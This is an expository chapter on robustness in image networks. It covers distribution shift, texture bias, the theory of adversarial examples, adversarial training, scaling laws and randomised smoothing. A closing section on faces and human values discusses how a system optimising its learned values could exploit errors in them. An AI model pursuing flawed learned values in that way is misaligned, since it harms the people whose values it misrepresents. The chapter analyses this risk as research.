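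In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 trained models and found similar lines for many other shifts. They stretched the axes so that differences near 0% and 100% were easier to see. A straight line then accounted for 99.6% of the variation on the rebuilt ImageNet set and 98.4% on satellite images from later years. Training longer or on more examples from the same source moved a model along the line but not off it.

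Older methods such as nearest neighbours and kernel machines fell on the same lines as deep networks. Whatever makes deep networks more accurate evidently helps on both sources, but it doesn't make them more tolerant of a change of source. Theory didn't predict this regularity. The standard guarantee only limits the difference between the two accuracies to some measure of distance between the sources, which allows almost any pattern when the sources are far apart.

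The lines also have exceptions. In one test, networks looked for tumours in tissue images from a hospital that had supplied none of the training images. Networks with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals scored from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95% on images from the new one. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also weakened the relation, as did one way of dividing a collection of wildlife photographs.

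*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the relation can even reverse when training data are noisy and contain many irrelevant features. Benign overfitting in a linear model suggests how this could happen. The many weak inputs that the model uses to memorise wrong labels do little harm on data from the original source, but they can cause large errors on data from a new source where they are strong.

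### Why CLIP left the line

CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images, was much less sensitive to several shifts. ImageNet networks typically lose about 12 points on the rebuilt test set, whereas CLIP models lost about 6. To separate this from ordinary accuracy, researchers calculate effective robustness,

ρ = accuracy on the new source − accuracy that the line predicts,

where the line comes from networks trained only on ImageNet.

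In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of the gain. They recovered the original captions for 463,622 ImageNet photographs and trained one network on the captions and another on the class labels of the same pictures. The two were about equally robust, so language alone wasn't the cause. Neither rewording the text that CLIP receives at test time nor training on ImageNet with similar loss functions gave a real gain. Earlier work had ruled out the number of images, since random subsets of a collection give the same effective robustness as the whole.

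Robustness depended on the source of the images. Fang and colleagues trained a network on nearly 15 million Flickr photographs without using the captions, then trained it further on the 11% whose captions contained exactly one ImageNet class name, using that name as the label. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same photographs with full captions. Captions matter mainly because they make it practical to train on a varied collection that nobody has labelled by hand.

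Later networks of this type have done better. Meta's Perception Encoder (2025) labelled about 85% of the original ImageNet test photographs correctly and about 80% of the rebuilt set. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and settings, it scored about 88%. When ObjectNet appeared in 2019, networks trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet. But the billions of web images used to train Perception Encoder may include many unusual positions and settings, so these scores don't show that it can recognise objects in conditions that are new to it.

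### Texture, shape and shortcuts

Geirhos et al. (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested whether networks rely more on shape or texture by using pictures in which the two conflict. One picture had the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and neither of its next two guesses was a cat. Counting only answers that matched either the shape or the texture of such pictures, people's answers matched the shape about 96% of the time and ResNet-50's about 22%.

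The researchers then repainted ImageNet's photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A network with the same architecture, trained on these pictures, classified by shape about 81% of the time. Convolution evidently doesn't prevent a network from using shape, but texture had been enough to classify the ordinary photographs.

Scale has also changed the result. In 2023, Google's ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion weights, chose shape 87% of the time. The original test may also exaggerate the bias, because it measures which cue a network follows when two conflict, not how much it depends on each. In 2025, Tom Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of cue at a time and found that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet rely mostly on local shape, meaning small pieces of outline. The curve detectors in InceptionV1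 fit this finding better than they fit the idea that such networks use only texture.

Texture is one of many possible shortcuts. John Zech and colleagues reported in 2018 that networks trained to find pneumonia in chest X-rays did worse at outside hospitals in three of five comparisons. The networks could identify an X-ray's hospital almost perfectly, and some hospitals had far more pneumonia patients than others. The hospital therefore helped predict the label in the training data without revealing anything about the patient's lungs.

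### How tiny changes add up

An attacker can make a network fail without changing the source of the images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) explains how with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds the products. Suppose a positive total means "dog". Subtracting a small amount ε from every number with a positive weight, and adding it to every number with a negative one, lowers the total by

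ε Σ|wᵢ|.

Each change is tiny, but all of them push the same way.

Suppose an image consists of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1, every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and ε is 1/255, a single grey level. Changing each number by ε against the sign of its weight lowers the total by 5.9. Under the usual formula for converting totals to probabilities, a picture with a total of 3 goes from 95% "dog" to 5%. Random changes of the same size typically shift the total by only about 0.015, because they mostly cancel. The deliberate change has about 388 times the effect, a factor equal to the square root of the number of inputs.

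A large number of inputs isn't enough to make a classifier vulnerable. If the true evidence is also spread over the whole picture, with an average strength of s per number, its total grows with the number of inputs just as the attack does, and the attack succeeds only if ε is larger than s. In the example, s is about half a grey level. A classifier that distinguishes all-white from all-black pictures by their average brightness has a much larger s, and no small change can fool it. This is why, as *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes, linear classifiers aren't always vulnerable. The classifier's boundary must also differ from the true one, since *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) points out that a change counts as adversarial only if it crosses the first without crossing the second.

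Deep networks aren't linear, but backpropagation can find a harmful direction by computing the slope of the loss with respect to the pixels instead of the weights. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes several steps that raise the loss while keeping the image within a fixed distance of the original.

The 2014 explanation assumes that a network is nearly linear near each image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this on networks whose output is made up of many linear pieces. The attack directions crossed more pieces than random directions did, so the assumption was wrong for those networks. This weakens the explanation but doesn't remove its main idea, because small changes can also add up in a nonlinear function.

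*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) relates these attacks to ordinary mistakes on noisy images. If the boundary is flat and random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per number causes an error 1% of the time, the boundary is only 0.23 from the clean image. A typical noisy image is 39 away. Reducing the error rate to one in a billion would move the boundary only to 0.6. A network can therefore be very reliable under random noise and still have a mistake close to almost every image.

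### Learning from images that look mislabelled

The linear argument depends on there being many cues that are each too weak to see. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that photographs contain such cues, which they call non-robust features, and that it makes sense for networks to use them if the aim is accuracy.

Their main experiment began with an ordinary trained network. For each training image, they picked a target class, altered the image slightly until the network assigned it to that class, and then labelled it with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog might now have the label "cat". They then trained a new network from scratch on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

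In one version, they picked the target classes at random. In another, they used a fixed rule that might assign every dog the target class "cat", so the visible evidence always pointed to the wrong class. A network that learned to label anything that looks like a dog "cat" would get ordinary dogs wrong. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test photographs. Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's photographs into a few broad classes.

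| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, target labels from a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10%. The new networks had learned to recognise ordinary cats from alterations that a person would hardly notice.

This also suggests why an attack designed for one network often works on another. Networks trained on similar photographs would pick up the same weak cues. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-rule images, and the networks that learned the most from those images were the easiest to fool with attacks made for the original network.

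They also tried removing the weak cues. Starting from an unrelated photograph, they adjusted the pixels until a network that resisted attacks represented it the same way as a given training image. Ordinary training on the resulting pictures produced a fairly resistant network. Vulnerability therefore depends on the images as well as the training method.

### Objections to the experiment

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) checked whether the alterations had introduced faint traces of visible features. A linear classifier limited to ten robust features and trained on the random-label images reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary photographs, so such traces probably explain some of the original success with those images. When trained on the fixed-rule images, the classifier reached only 6.8%, which is below chance. The original result for the fixed-rule images is therefore much more convincing,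 although the accuracy was lower.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) built attacks that contain no useful cues. Each step pushed the target network towards the wrong class while pushing ten other networks towards the right one. These attacks still fooled their target 98.6% of the time, but they fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment, a new network trained on these images scored 2.5% on ordinary photographs, compared with 23.7% for one trained on ordinary PGD images.

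He also showed that memorising can create the weakness by itself. His pictures were almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and one label in ten was wrong. With black as −1 and white as 1, a good classifier could tolerate changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A network was still robust after a single pass through the data, but once it had memorised 10,000 examples, changes of 0.01 per pixel flipped its answer on almost every test picture.

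In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues answer that they never claimed all adversarial examples exploit useful cues. They argue that eliminating overfitting and similar faults would not be enough to get rid of adversarial examples. They also reply to Eric Wallace, who suggested that the new network merely copies the old one. They think it does copy features, but say this wouldn't lead to good accuracy on ordinary photographs unless the features were useful.

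Non-robust features may be useful for fewer kinds of training than this suggests. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that these features were of little use for training methods without labels, such as reconstructing hidden parts of an image. They compare the features to shortcuts that work only for one kind of training. This doesn't contradict the fixed-rule experiment, which concerned classification, but a "real property of photographs" isn't necessarily one that every good visual system would need.

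### Interference between features

Superposition is another possible explanation, because features that share neurons can interfere with one another. In the earlier example of two neurons representing five concepts, raising the two neighbours of "dog" by 0.1 each and lowering the other two concepts by 0.1 each adds 0.22 to the readout for "dog", although "dog" itself hasn't changed. With thousands of features, an attacker could produce a large error by combining many small activations that rarely occur together in photographs.

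In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues tested this in small networks whose feature directions they could read from the weights. They calculated the most effective attack and compared it with the one that PGD found. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, ranged from 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions to 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. The share of attacks that transferred between two networks rose from 5% to 98% as their feature arrangements became more similar. Attacks on vision transformers with an artificially narrow layer also followed the predicted pattern.

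Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, make the stronger claim that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. In their small networks, vulnerability generally rose with superposition, and training against attacks reduced both. They could not change superposition directly in a full-sized image network, but they found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activity of robust networks more accurately, and took this as a sign of less superposition.

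They say they can think of no other explanation for that result, but Ilyas and colleagues' account offers one. If training against attacks makes a network drop thousands of weak cues, an autoencoder has fewer features to reconstruct, whether or not the cues overlapped. Attacks can also succeed without superposition, as the linear classifier shows and Stevinson and colleagues accept. The experiments establish superposition as a possible cause, but how much it contributes in ordinary image networks is unknown, particularly since researchers still disagree about how common it is.

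### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training is the main defence. Instead of the loss on each training image, it minimises the highest loss that an attacker could cause:

minimise over θ: average of max L(x + δ, y; θ), with the maximum over all permitted changes δ.

In practice, PGD searches for the worst δ before each update of the weights. With ten attack steps per update, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation.

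A small example, based on a model by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues, shows why adversarial training can lower accuracy. Suppose the correct answer is +1 or −1. One input is +1 or −1 and matches the answer 90% of the time. A hundred weaker inputs each average 0.2 times the answer, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The sign of their sum is correct 97.7% of the time. But an attacker who can change each input by 0.4 can reverse their average, and accuracy falls to 2.3%. The same attack can't change the sign of the strong input, so a classifier that uses only that input still scores 90%. Adversarial training would favour this classifier, which lowers accuracy without an attacker from 97.7% to 90%.

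Accuracy and robustness don't always conflict. Ilyas and colleagues describe problems in which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training finds an accurate one that isn't robust.

*VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust networks with ordinary versions of the same architecture as well as with leaderboard scores, because a leaderboard comparison mixes the accuracy lost to adversarial training with differences in design. One such pair uses a wide version of ResNet-50, which scores about 78.5% on ImageNet with ordinary training. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested an adversarially trained version on 1,000 photographs, where it scored 70.5% on clean images and 40.0% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The attacks could change each colour value in an image by up to 4/255 of its range.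 In the same tests, a newer convolutional design scored 75.0% on clean images and 53.6% under attack.

The strongest published networks do somewhat better. In 2024 Sajjad Amini and colleagues reported 62.1% accuracy under attack on ImageNet, and 75.3% on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, whereas ordinary networks score close to 100% on clean CIFAR-10 images. Perfect accuracy under attack may be impossible. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues estimated in the same year that people would reach only about 90% on attacked CIFAR-10 images, because some of the permitted changes make such small pictures ambiguous.

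More data may be part of the answer. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the algorithm. In their simple model of two noisy classes, it needs more by a factor at least on the order of the square root of the number of inputs. For an ImageNet picture, that square root is again 388.

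### How large a robust network must be

Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke argue in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021) that robustness also requires size. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. A function that fits n noisy examples of d numbers each, using p adjustable weights, must have an L of at least roughly

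√(nd/p).

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions. If L is small, the function's output is almost the same for nearly all inputs, so the probability that a given function matches n noisy labels is only about e^(−nd/L²). Varying p weights produces about e^p noticeably different functions. For one of them to fit, p must be at least nd/L², which rearranges to the bound.

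A network can memorise the labels of n training images with about n weights, but it needs about nd weights to do so smoothly, where d is the number of input values per image. For ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs, nd is about 180 billion. AlexNet had 60 million weights, so ignoring constants, its L, the maximum rate at which its output changes with its input, would have to be at least 55.

The figure depends heavily on what counts as a dimension. If d is the intrinsic dimension of photographs, which Pope and colleagues put at 26 to 43, then nd is at most 52 million and AlexNet was already large enough. In that case, the theorem limits only how the output changes from one natural image to another, and attacks may produce images that are not natural. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a weaker bound of about √(n/p) for arbitrary data, which requires no more than about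 n weights. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends the original result to functions with several outputs, among other cases.

Under the law, fitting noisy labels smoothly also requires a large enough network, but size doesn't guarantee smoothness. A large network may still fit them with a very steep function, as those trained in the ordinary way do.

### Which failures the explanations predicted

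Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial examples in 2013, before most of the evidence for current explanations of why deep networks succeed had appeared. We can still ask whether those explanations would have led anyone to expect the failures.

If networks prefer simple functions, we should expect them to learn shortcuts. "Cow if there is grass" is a simpler rule than anything involving legs and horns. Networks also learn strong patterns early, which is another reason to expect shortcuts. But without an agreed measure of simplicity, nobody can predict which cue will be simplest for a network.

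For adversarial examples, different measures of simplicity favour opposite rules. In the example with one strong input and a hundred weak ones, the shortest rule uses only the strong input and is robust. But gradient descent on a linear model is biased towards small weights, which favours the vulnerable rule that relies on the weak inputs. Producing an output of 1 from the strong input takes a weight of 1, whose square is 1, while producing it from the weak inputs takes a hundred weights of 0.05, whose squares add up to only 0.25.

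The cue-conflict test clearly showed that the networks of 2018 did not make human mistakes, although their resemblance to brains would suggest that they should. Some overlap exists, however. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), people who saw adversarial images could guess computers' labels at rates well above chance for most of the images. In 2022 Chong Guo and colleagues designed attacks on single neurons in monkeys' visual cortex and found them about as sensitive as units in adversarially trained networks. If monkeys nevertheless recognise such images correctly, something beyond the single neuron must protect them, and a score for predicting single neurons would not measure it.

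The theory of compositional functions implies that adversarial examples need not exist. Its bounds guarantee that some deep network of moderate size stays close to the correct function at every possible input, so a small change that leaves the correct answer the same would leave that network's answer nearly the same too. But the bounds don't show that training will find such a network, and the ordinary loss depends only on the training images, not on images that differ from them by a single grey level.

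## What theory can predict and control in a trained network

Many different networks have a low loss on the same training images, and someone about to train one would like to know which they will get. Researchers can predict a large image network's average error fairly well from smaller networks. They find it much harder to predict which photographs the large network will get wrong, or to rule out particular mistakes.

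### Forecasting error from smaller networks

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the errors of small networks and then use to forecast the errors of larger ones. The simplest is a power law,

E = aN^(−α),

where N is the number of weights and the constants a and α come from measurements. The same form often works when N is the number of training images or the amount of computing.

*Pixel is All You Need* (2026) fits a power law relating error to the number of weights in networks that work through problems by generating a series of images. On tasks that included multiplication, the median error fell from 0.174 with 7.6 million weights to 0.064 with 130 million. The fitted exponent was 0.36, so halving the error takes about seven times as many weights. A network with 458 million weights is 3.52 times as large as the one with 130 million, so its forecast error is 0.064 × 3.52^(−0.36),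 or about 0.04. The researchers left this network out of the fit, and its error was 2% below the forecast. On a second task, tracing curves, the error was 8% above the forecast.

Recognition improves more slowly with computing. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) fitted a power law to networks of the CLIP type. One network scored 77.97% on ImageNet after processing 34 billion training examples, counting repeats, and the power law predicted 79.73% for twice as many. Doubling the computing would therefore cut the error from 22.0% to 20.3%, removing about 8% of the mistakes. At that rate, halving the error would take roughly 300 times as much computing.

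A pure power law would eventually bring the error down to zero, which ambiguous and mislabelled photographs make impossible. Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, therefore used

E = a(C + d)^(−b) + c,

where C is the computing spent on training. The constant c is the error that remains however much computing one adds. The constant d corrects the curve for tiny networks, which do better than a power law predicts because even a network that always names the commonest class is sometimes right. Zhai and colleagues trained vision transformers with 5 million to 2 billion weights on up to 3 billion images. A plain power law fitted the best results over more than a hundredfold range of computing, but the largest networks fell short of it.

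The forecast also depends on the network and its training set growing together. In one test, Zhai and colleagues froze each network's features and fitted a linear classifier to ten ImageNet photographs per class. A network with 303 million weights that had learned its features from 30 million images stopped improving at 27% error. The same design reached 19% when it learned from larger collections.

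Small runs often give little information about c. Suppose the true error is 10% + 30% × C^(−0.3), which is 25.0% at C = 10 and 17.5% at C = 100. A pure power law through those two points forecasts an error of 4.2% at C = 1,000,000, where the true error is 10.5%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends testing any fitted law on larger runs not used in the fit. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) does this for image-text networks, fitting its curves only to runs below a chosen amount of computing.

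*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) points out that even with the right formula, a small error in the exponent matters more the further one extrapolates. If the exponent is wrong by 0.02, the forecast is off by about 2.5% for a network 3.5 times larger and by about 15% for one a thousand times larger.

### Where the exponents come from

Researchers measure these exponents but mostly can't derive them. According to Simon and colleagues, no existing framework robustly predicts them from the data and architecture across realistic settings.

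Most explanations start from a power law in the data, such as a long list of patterns that get steadily rarer. A network that learned the common patterns first would then improve ever more slowly. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes instead that generic features of training fix the exponents, while the data and the details of the architecture change only the constant a. If so, the loss should fall as the number of weights to the power of −1/3. The exponents of 0.36 and 0.34 in the example above are close to that, but the proposal concerns language models and has not been fully verified. A good fit to a power law doesn't favour either explanation, since both predict one.

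For language, a derivation now exists. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, consider models limited by the amount of training text. Suppose the correlation between two words n places apart falls as n^(−β). With P words of text, sampling noise hides correlations smaller than about 1/√P, so a model can make use of context only up to a length of about P^(1/(2β)). If the uncertainty that longer context would remove falls as n^(−γ), the avoidable part of the loss falls as

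P^(−γ/(2β)).

Researchers can measure both β and γ from the text without training a network. The predicted exponents closely matched those of models that Cagnetta and colleagues trained on two collections of text. A photograph has no single reading order along which to measure β and γ, so the formula doesn't apply directly to image recognition.

### Carrying a learning rate to a larger network

Theory has been more useful for choosing the learning rate. Finding a good rate by trial and error means training a network many times, which is practical for a small network but not for a very large one. The best rate for a small network is usually too high for a wide one, so it can't simply be reused.

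A single unit that adds up m weighted inputs shows why. The weights start out random, so the terms mostly cancel and the sum grows only as √m. A training step changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the changes add up and shift the sum in proportion to m. The optimiser Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate. With the same learning rate, making a layer four times as wide means each step shifts the next layer's sums about four times as much.

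The Maximal Update Parameterization, or μP, is a set of rules that corrects for this. With Adam, it divides the learning rate for the hidden layers by their width, so a rate of 0.001 at a width of 256 becomes 0.00025 at 1,024. It also rescales the starting weights and the output so that features keep changing however wide the network is, which distinguishes rich from lazy training. In 2022 Greg Yang and colleagues tuned a language model with 40 million weights and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7% as much computation as training the large model once.

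A similar rule covers batch size. Two SGD steps on two small batches move the weights about as far as one step on the combined batch at twice the learning rate. So doubling the batch size and the learning rate while halving the number of steps leaves the path of training nearly unchanged.

The theory behind μP describes networks as their width goes to infinity. As Simon and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't fully explain why the best learning rate stabilises at the much smaller widths people use. Loss is also harder to predict when a model isn't well tuned. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) tested several formulas for predicting a larger model's loss under any choice of settings, and none was as accurate as an ordinary scaling law is for well-tuned models.

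### Equal scores from different networks

Two networks predicted to have the same error can still behave differently. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. The network it returns may depend on the random seed, a number that sets, among other things, the starting weights and the order of the training images.

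They trained the convolutional network ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the seed. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images, and fine-tuned it on ImageNet 30 times. They then tested all the networks on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual poses, and on deliberately degraded ImageNet photographs. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between seeds in brackets.

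| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The 50 copies of ResNet-50 performed almost identically on ordinary photographs. On pixelated ones, the spread in accuracy was 24 times as large, so one seed might give 15% and another 24%, and much of this variation is due to chance. The spread depends on the kind of change. On ObjectNet, accuracy fell by about 50 points, and the drop was nearly the same for every copy, so that failure is a property of the training procedure.

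D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in medical networks. Networks that graded eye disease from photographs of the retina performed about equally well on photographs from familiar cameras, but their performance varied more on those from a type of camera missing from the training data. Networks that classified skin conditions had similar overall accuracy but differed in accuracy on particular skin types. A hospital that checked only the overall score would have had no reason to choose one network over another.

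Variation between seeds also makes it harder to tell whether a new method is better than an old one. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. Two equally good methods, each run once, will then differ by at least a point about 48% of the time. *Accounting for Underspecification* (Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra, 2025) adds this source of variation to a statistical method for estimating how often claims of improvement in medical imaging are false.

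### The case for a learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues think that a theory of the kind physicists have for moving bodies is within reach, and they call it learning mechanics. It would describe how the weights move under the slopes of the loss, much as classical mechanics describes how objects move under forces. They offer five lines of evidence:

- Some simplified networks, such as deep linear networks, have exact solutions.
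- Large networks become simpler in certain limits, such as infinite width.
- Simple laws relate quantities averaged over many weights or images. Examples are scaling laws, the edge of stability and the formula for first-layer features.
- Researchers can separate the effects of hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate and the width, and work out how to adjust one when another changes.
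- Some behaviour recurs across architectures and kinds of data, which suggests a common cause.

The third and fourth lines have produced the most useful predictions so far. The fifth is promising because a theory of the behaviour that networks share could ignore most of the details of any one network. In a few cases it has led to detailed predictions, as when Kamb and Ganguli used locality and weight sharing to predict the pictures that networks generate.

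Simon and colleagues are also encouraged that networks are easy to measure. Experimenters can record every weight, slope and loss during training and repeat the whole process with one thing changed, which is impossible with a brain or a species. Since nothing about the procedure is hidden, Simon and colleagues see complexity as the main obstacle.

Their ten open questions show how much theory still lacks. They include how to build a solvable model that is both deep and nonlinear, how to describe the structure in natural data, and what measure of complexity training minimises. Also open are how to define a feature formally and how to tell when two networks have learned similar representations. Other questions are why curvature rises during training, how it relates to generalisation, and why some optimisers work better than others. The rest are whether finite networks approximate infinite ones,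 whether theory can eliminate hyperparameters altogether, and whether it can predict scaling exponents.

Most of these are also gaps in the existing explanations of image recognition. The paper lists them openly, but they make its title's confident prediction that there "will be" a theory look more like a research programme than a conclusion from the evidence.

### What the critics think is missing

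Critics of the paper object that learning mechanics has had few applications and has mostly explained results that experimenters already knew. They accept that rules for scaling hyperparameters are an exception, but say that one can find these by experiment or derive them from simple models. The argument about a unit with m inputs supports this second point, since it gives the main correction for width in a few lines. But the full theory also shows which combinations of settings preserve feature learning in the limit of infinite width, which an engineer would otherwise have to find by trial and error.

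The more serious complaint is that learning mechanics doesn't try to explain what a particular network computes. Its laws concern averages, and the 50 copies of ResNet-50 had the same average error on ordinary photographs. A better theory might predict how widely their accuracy on pixelated images would vary. But someone would still have to examine the copies to find out which one relies on which cue.

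Simon and colleagues accept this limit. They compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of circuits inside networks to biology, and the study of a model's overall behaviour to psychology. They expect learning mechanics to help the study of circuits by making its assumptions precise, such as the assumption that a feature corresponds to a direction in a layer's activity. The critics doubt that this would be enough to check a particular network for dangerous behaviour.

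Some of the paper's readers argue that if decades of increasingly sophisticated work on training have contributed so little to the largest models, the field may be missing a theory of data. The no-free-lunch argument seems to support them, because a learner can generalise only if its problems have suitable structure. Their opponents reply that the argument also requires a suitable learner, and that nobody has shown a theory of data would be any more useful in practice.

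The evidence from images favours the reply. Zhang and colleagues' convolutional network did far better than their fully connected one after training on the same photographs, so a description of the photographs alone could not explain the difference. But CLIP's tolerance for new sources of images depended mainly on its training data, and theorists have no good way to describe what made those data better. Simon and colleagues say that both kinds of theory are necessary, and this seems right.

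### A guarantee that needs no understanding

Learning mechanics is meant to predict typical behaviour accurately, but an attacker looks for the worst case. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee about the worst case without any theory of how the network works.

The method turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify an image, a program makes many copies of it and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy. It runs f on all the copies and returns the most common answer. Suppose f gives the leading answer with probability p_A and every other answer with probability at most p_B. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that no change to the image shorter than

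R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can alter g's answer. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, so the certified radius R is about 0.64.

The proof considers the worst case, which is the classifier whose answer changes with the smallest change to the image. Changing the image by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r, and the worst-case classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to this movement. If 90% of the cloud lies on the correct side, its centre is 1.28 standard deviations from the boundary, a distance of 0.64. The correct answer keeps its majority until the cloud has moved that far. Any other classifier with the same probabilities can tolerate at least as large a change.

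The argument uses only the probabilities, so f could be a network of any design, and the input doesn't have to be an image. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extends the idea to the labels in a training set, which limits how far an attacker can change a prediction by altering some of them.

A radius of 0.64 is small compared with the distance between photographs. An ImageNet picture of the usual size has 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. If two pictures differ by about 0.3 per number, they are about 116 apart, or about 180 times the certified radius. Even changing every number by one grey level moves a picture a distance of 1.5, which is outside the radius. On CIFAR-10's smaller pictures, the same radius allows a change of almost three grey levels in every number.

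More noise gives a larger radius only if f can still recognise the noisy pictures. In the 2019 experiments, the best ImageNet classifier gave a correct and certified answer for 49% of test photographs at a radius of 0.5. Sampling also limits the radius, because the program has to estimate p_A from a finite number of copies. Even if 100,000 copies all get the same answer, one can be 99.9% confident only that p_A is at least 0.99993. With σ = 0.5, that certifies a radius of 1.9.

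The certified answer can also be wrong. A network that recognises cows by the grass under them might label nearly every noisy copy of an empty meadow "cow", and the certificate would then guarantee that this wrong label stays the same under small changes to the image.

### What testing and interpretability can add

Testing can reveal such a mistake if someone thinks to show the network an empty meadow. It can also put an upper bound on the error rate for a known source of images. If a network makes no mistakes on 3,000 photographs drawn at random from a source, its error rate on that source is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. This bound doesn't apply to images from a new camera or a new hospital, or to images that an attacker chooses because they cause mistakes.

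Interpretability can help researchers decide which tests to run. Few people would have thought to test a lipstick detector by replacing the eyes in photographs if Radhakrishnan and colleagues' formula had not highlighted that region.

A network may use other cues besides the one researchers have found. Even in the curve-detecting circuits of InceptionV1, researchers have not worked out what many of the small weights do. Ignoring small contributions is risky because thousands of them can together change the network's answer, as adversarial examples show.

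In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose to address this with renormalisation, a method from physics. Physicists use it to replace the fine details of a material with a few averaged quantities while keeping track of which details still matter at larger scales. For a network, the aim would be to produce a simplified description and a limit on how much the omitted details could change the output. The proposal is a research agenda, and the researchers acknowledge that it may produce only a warning sign for when a simplification is unsafe. Until such limits exist, an explanation of a network can justify more confidence in it but can't rule out a hidden failure.

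### Human faces and human values

In 2022 Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI, argued that AI systems might learn human values as well as image networks learn faces. She was responding to a common worry that human values are so intricate that a slightly wrong version of them would be disastrous. She replied that faces are intricate too, and a face without a nose would be badly wrong, yet networks trained on photographs generate convincing faces.

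Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein answered that these networks produce typical faces, whereas a system that pursued its learned values would search for whatever scored highest on those values. Searching for the image that a face detector rates highest usually produces something that doesn't look like a face.

Adversarial examples support this reply. They show that a learned concept can be accurate on nearly every photograph and still fail when someone optimises an image against it. Searching for high scores can find errors that random sampling is likely to miss. Suppose a face classifier is wrong about one image in a million, but gives those images its highest scores. Someone who looks at 100 random images has a 99.99% chance of seeing no mistakes, while a search through ten million images for the highest score is almost certain to return a misclassified one.

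How badly this turns out depends on the network and on which options the search considers. In 2019 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues optimised images against a classifier that had undergone adversarial training, and the results contained recognisable objects. This training evidently brings a learned concept closer to the human one, but even the best of these classifiers still make many mistakes under attack. A system that chose only among ordinary options would also run into fewer of its own errors, as a face generator does by staying close to its training photographs.

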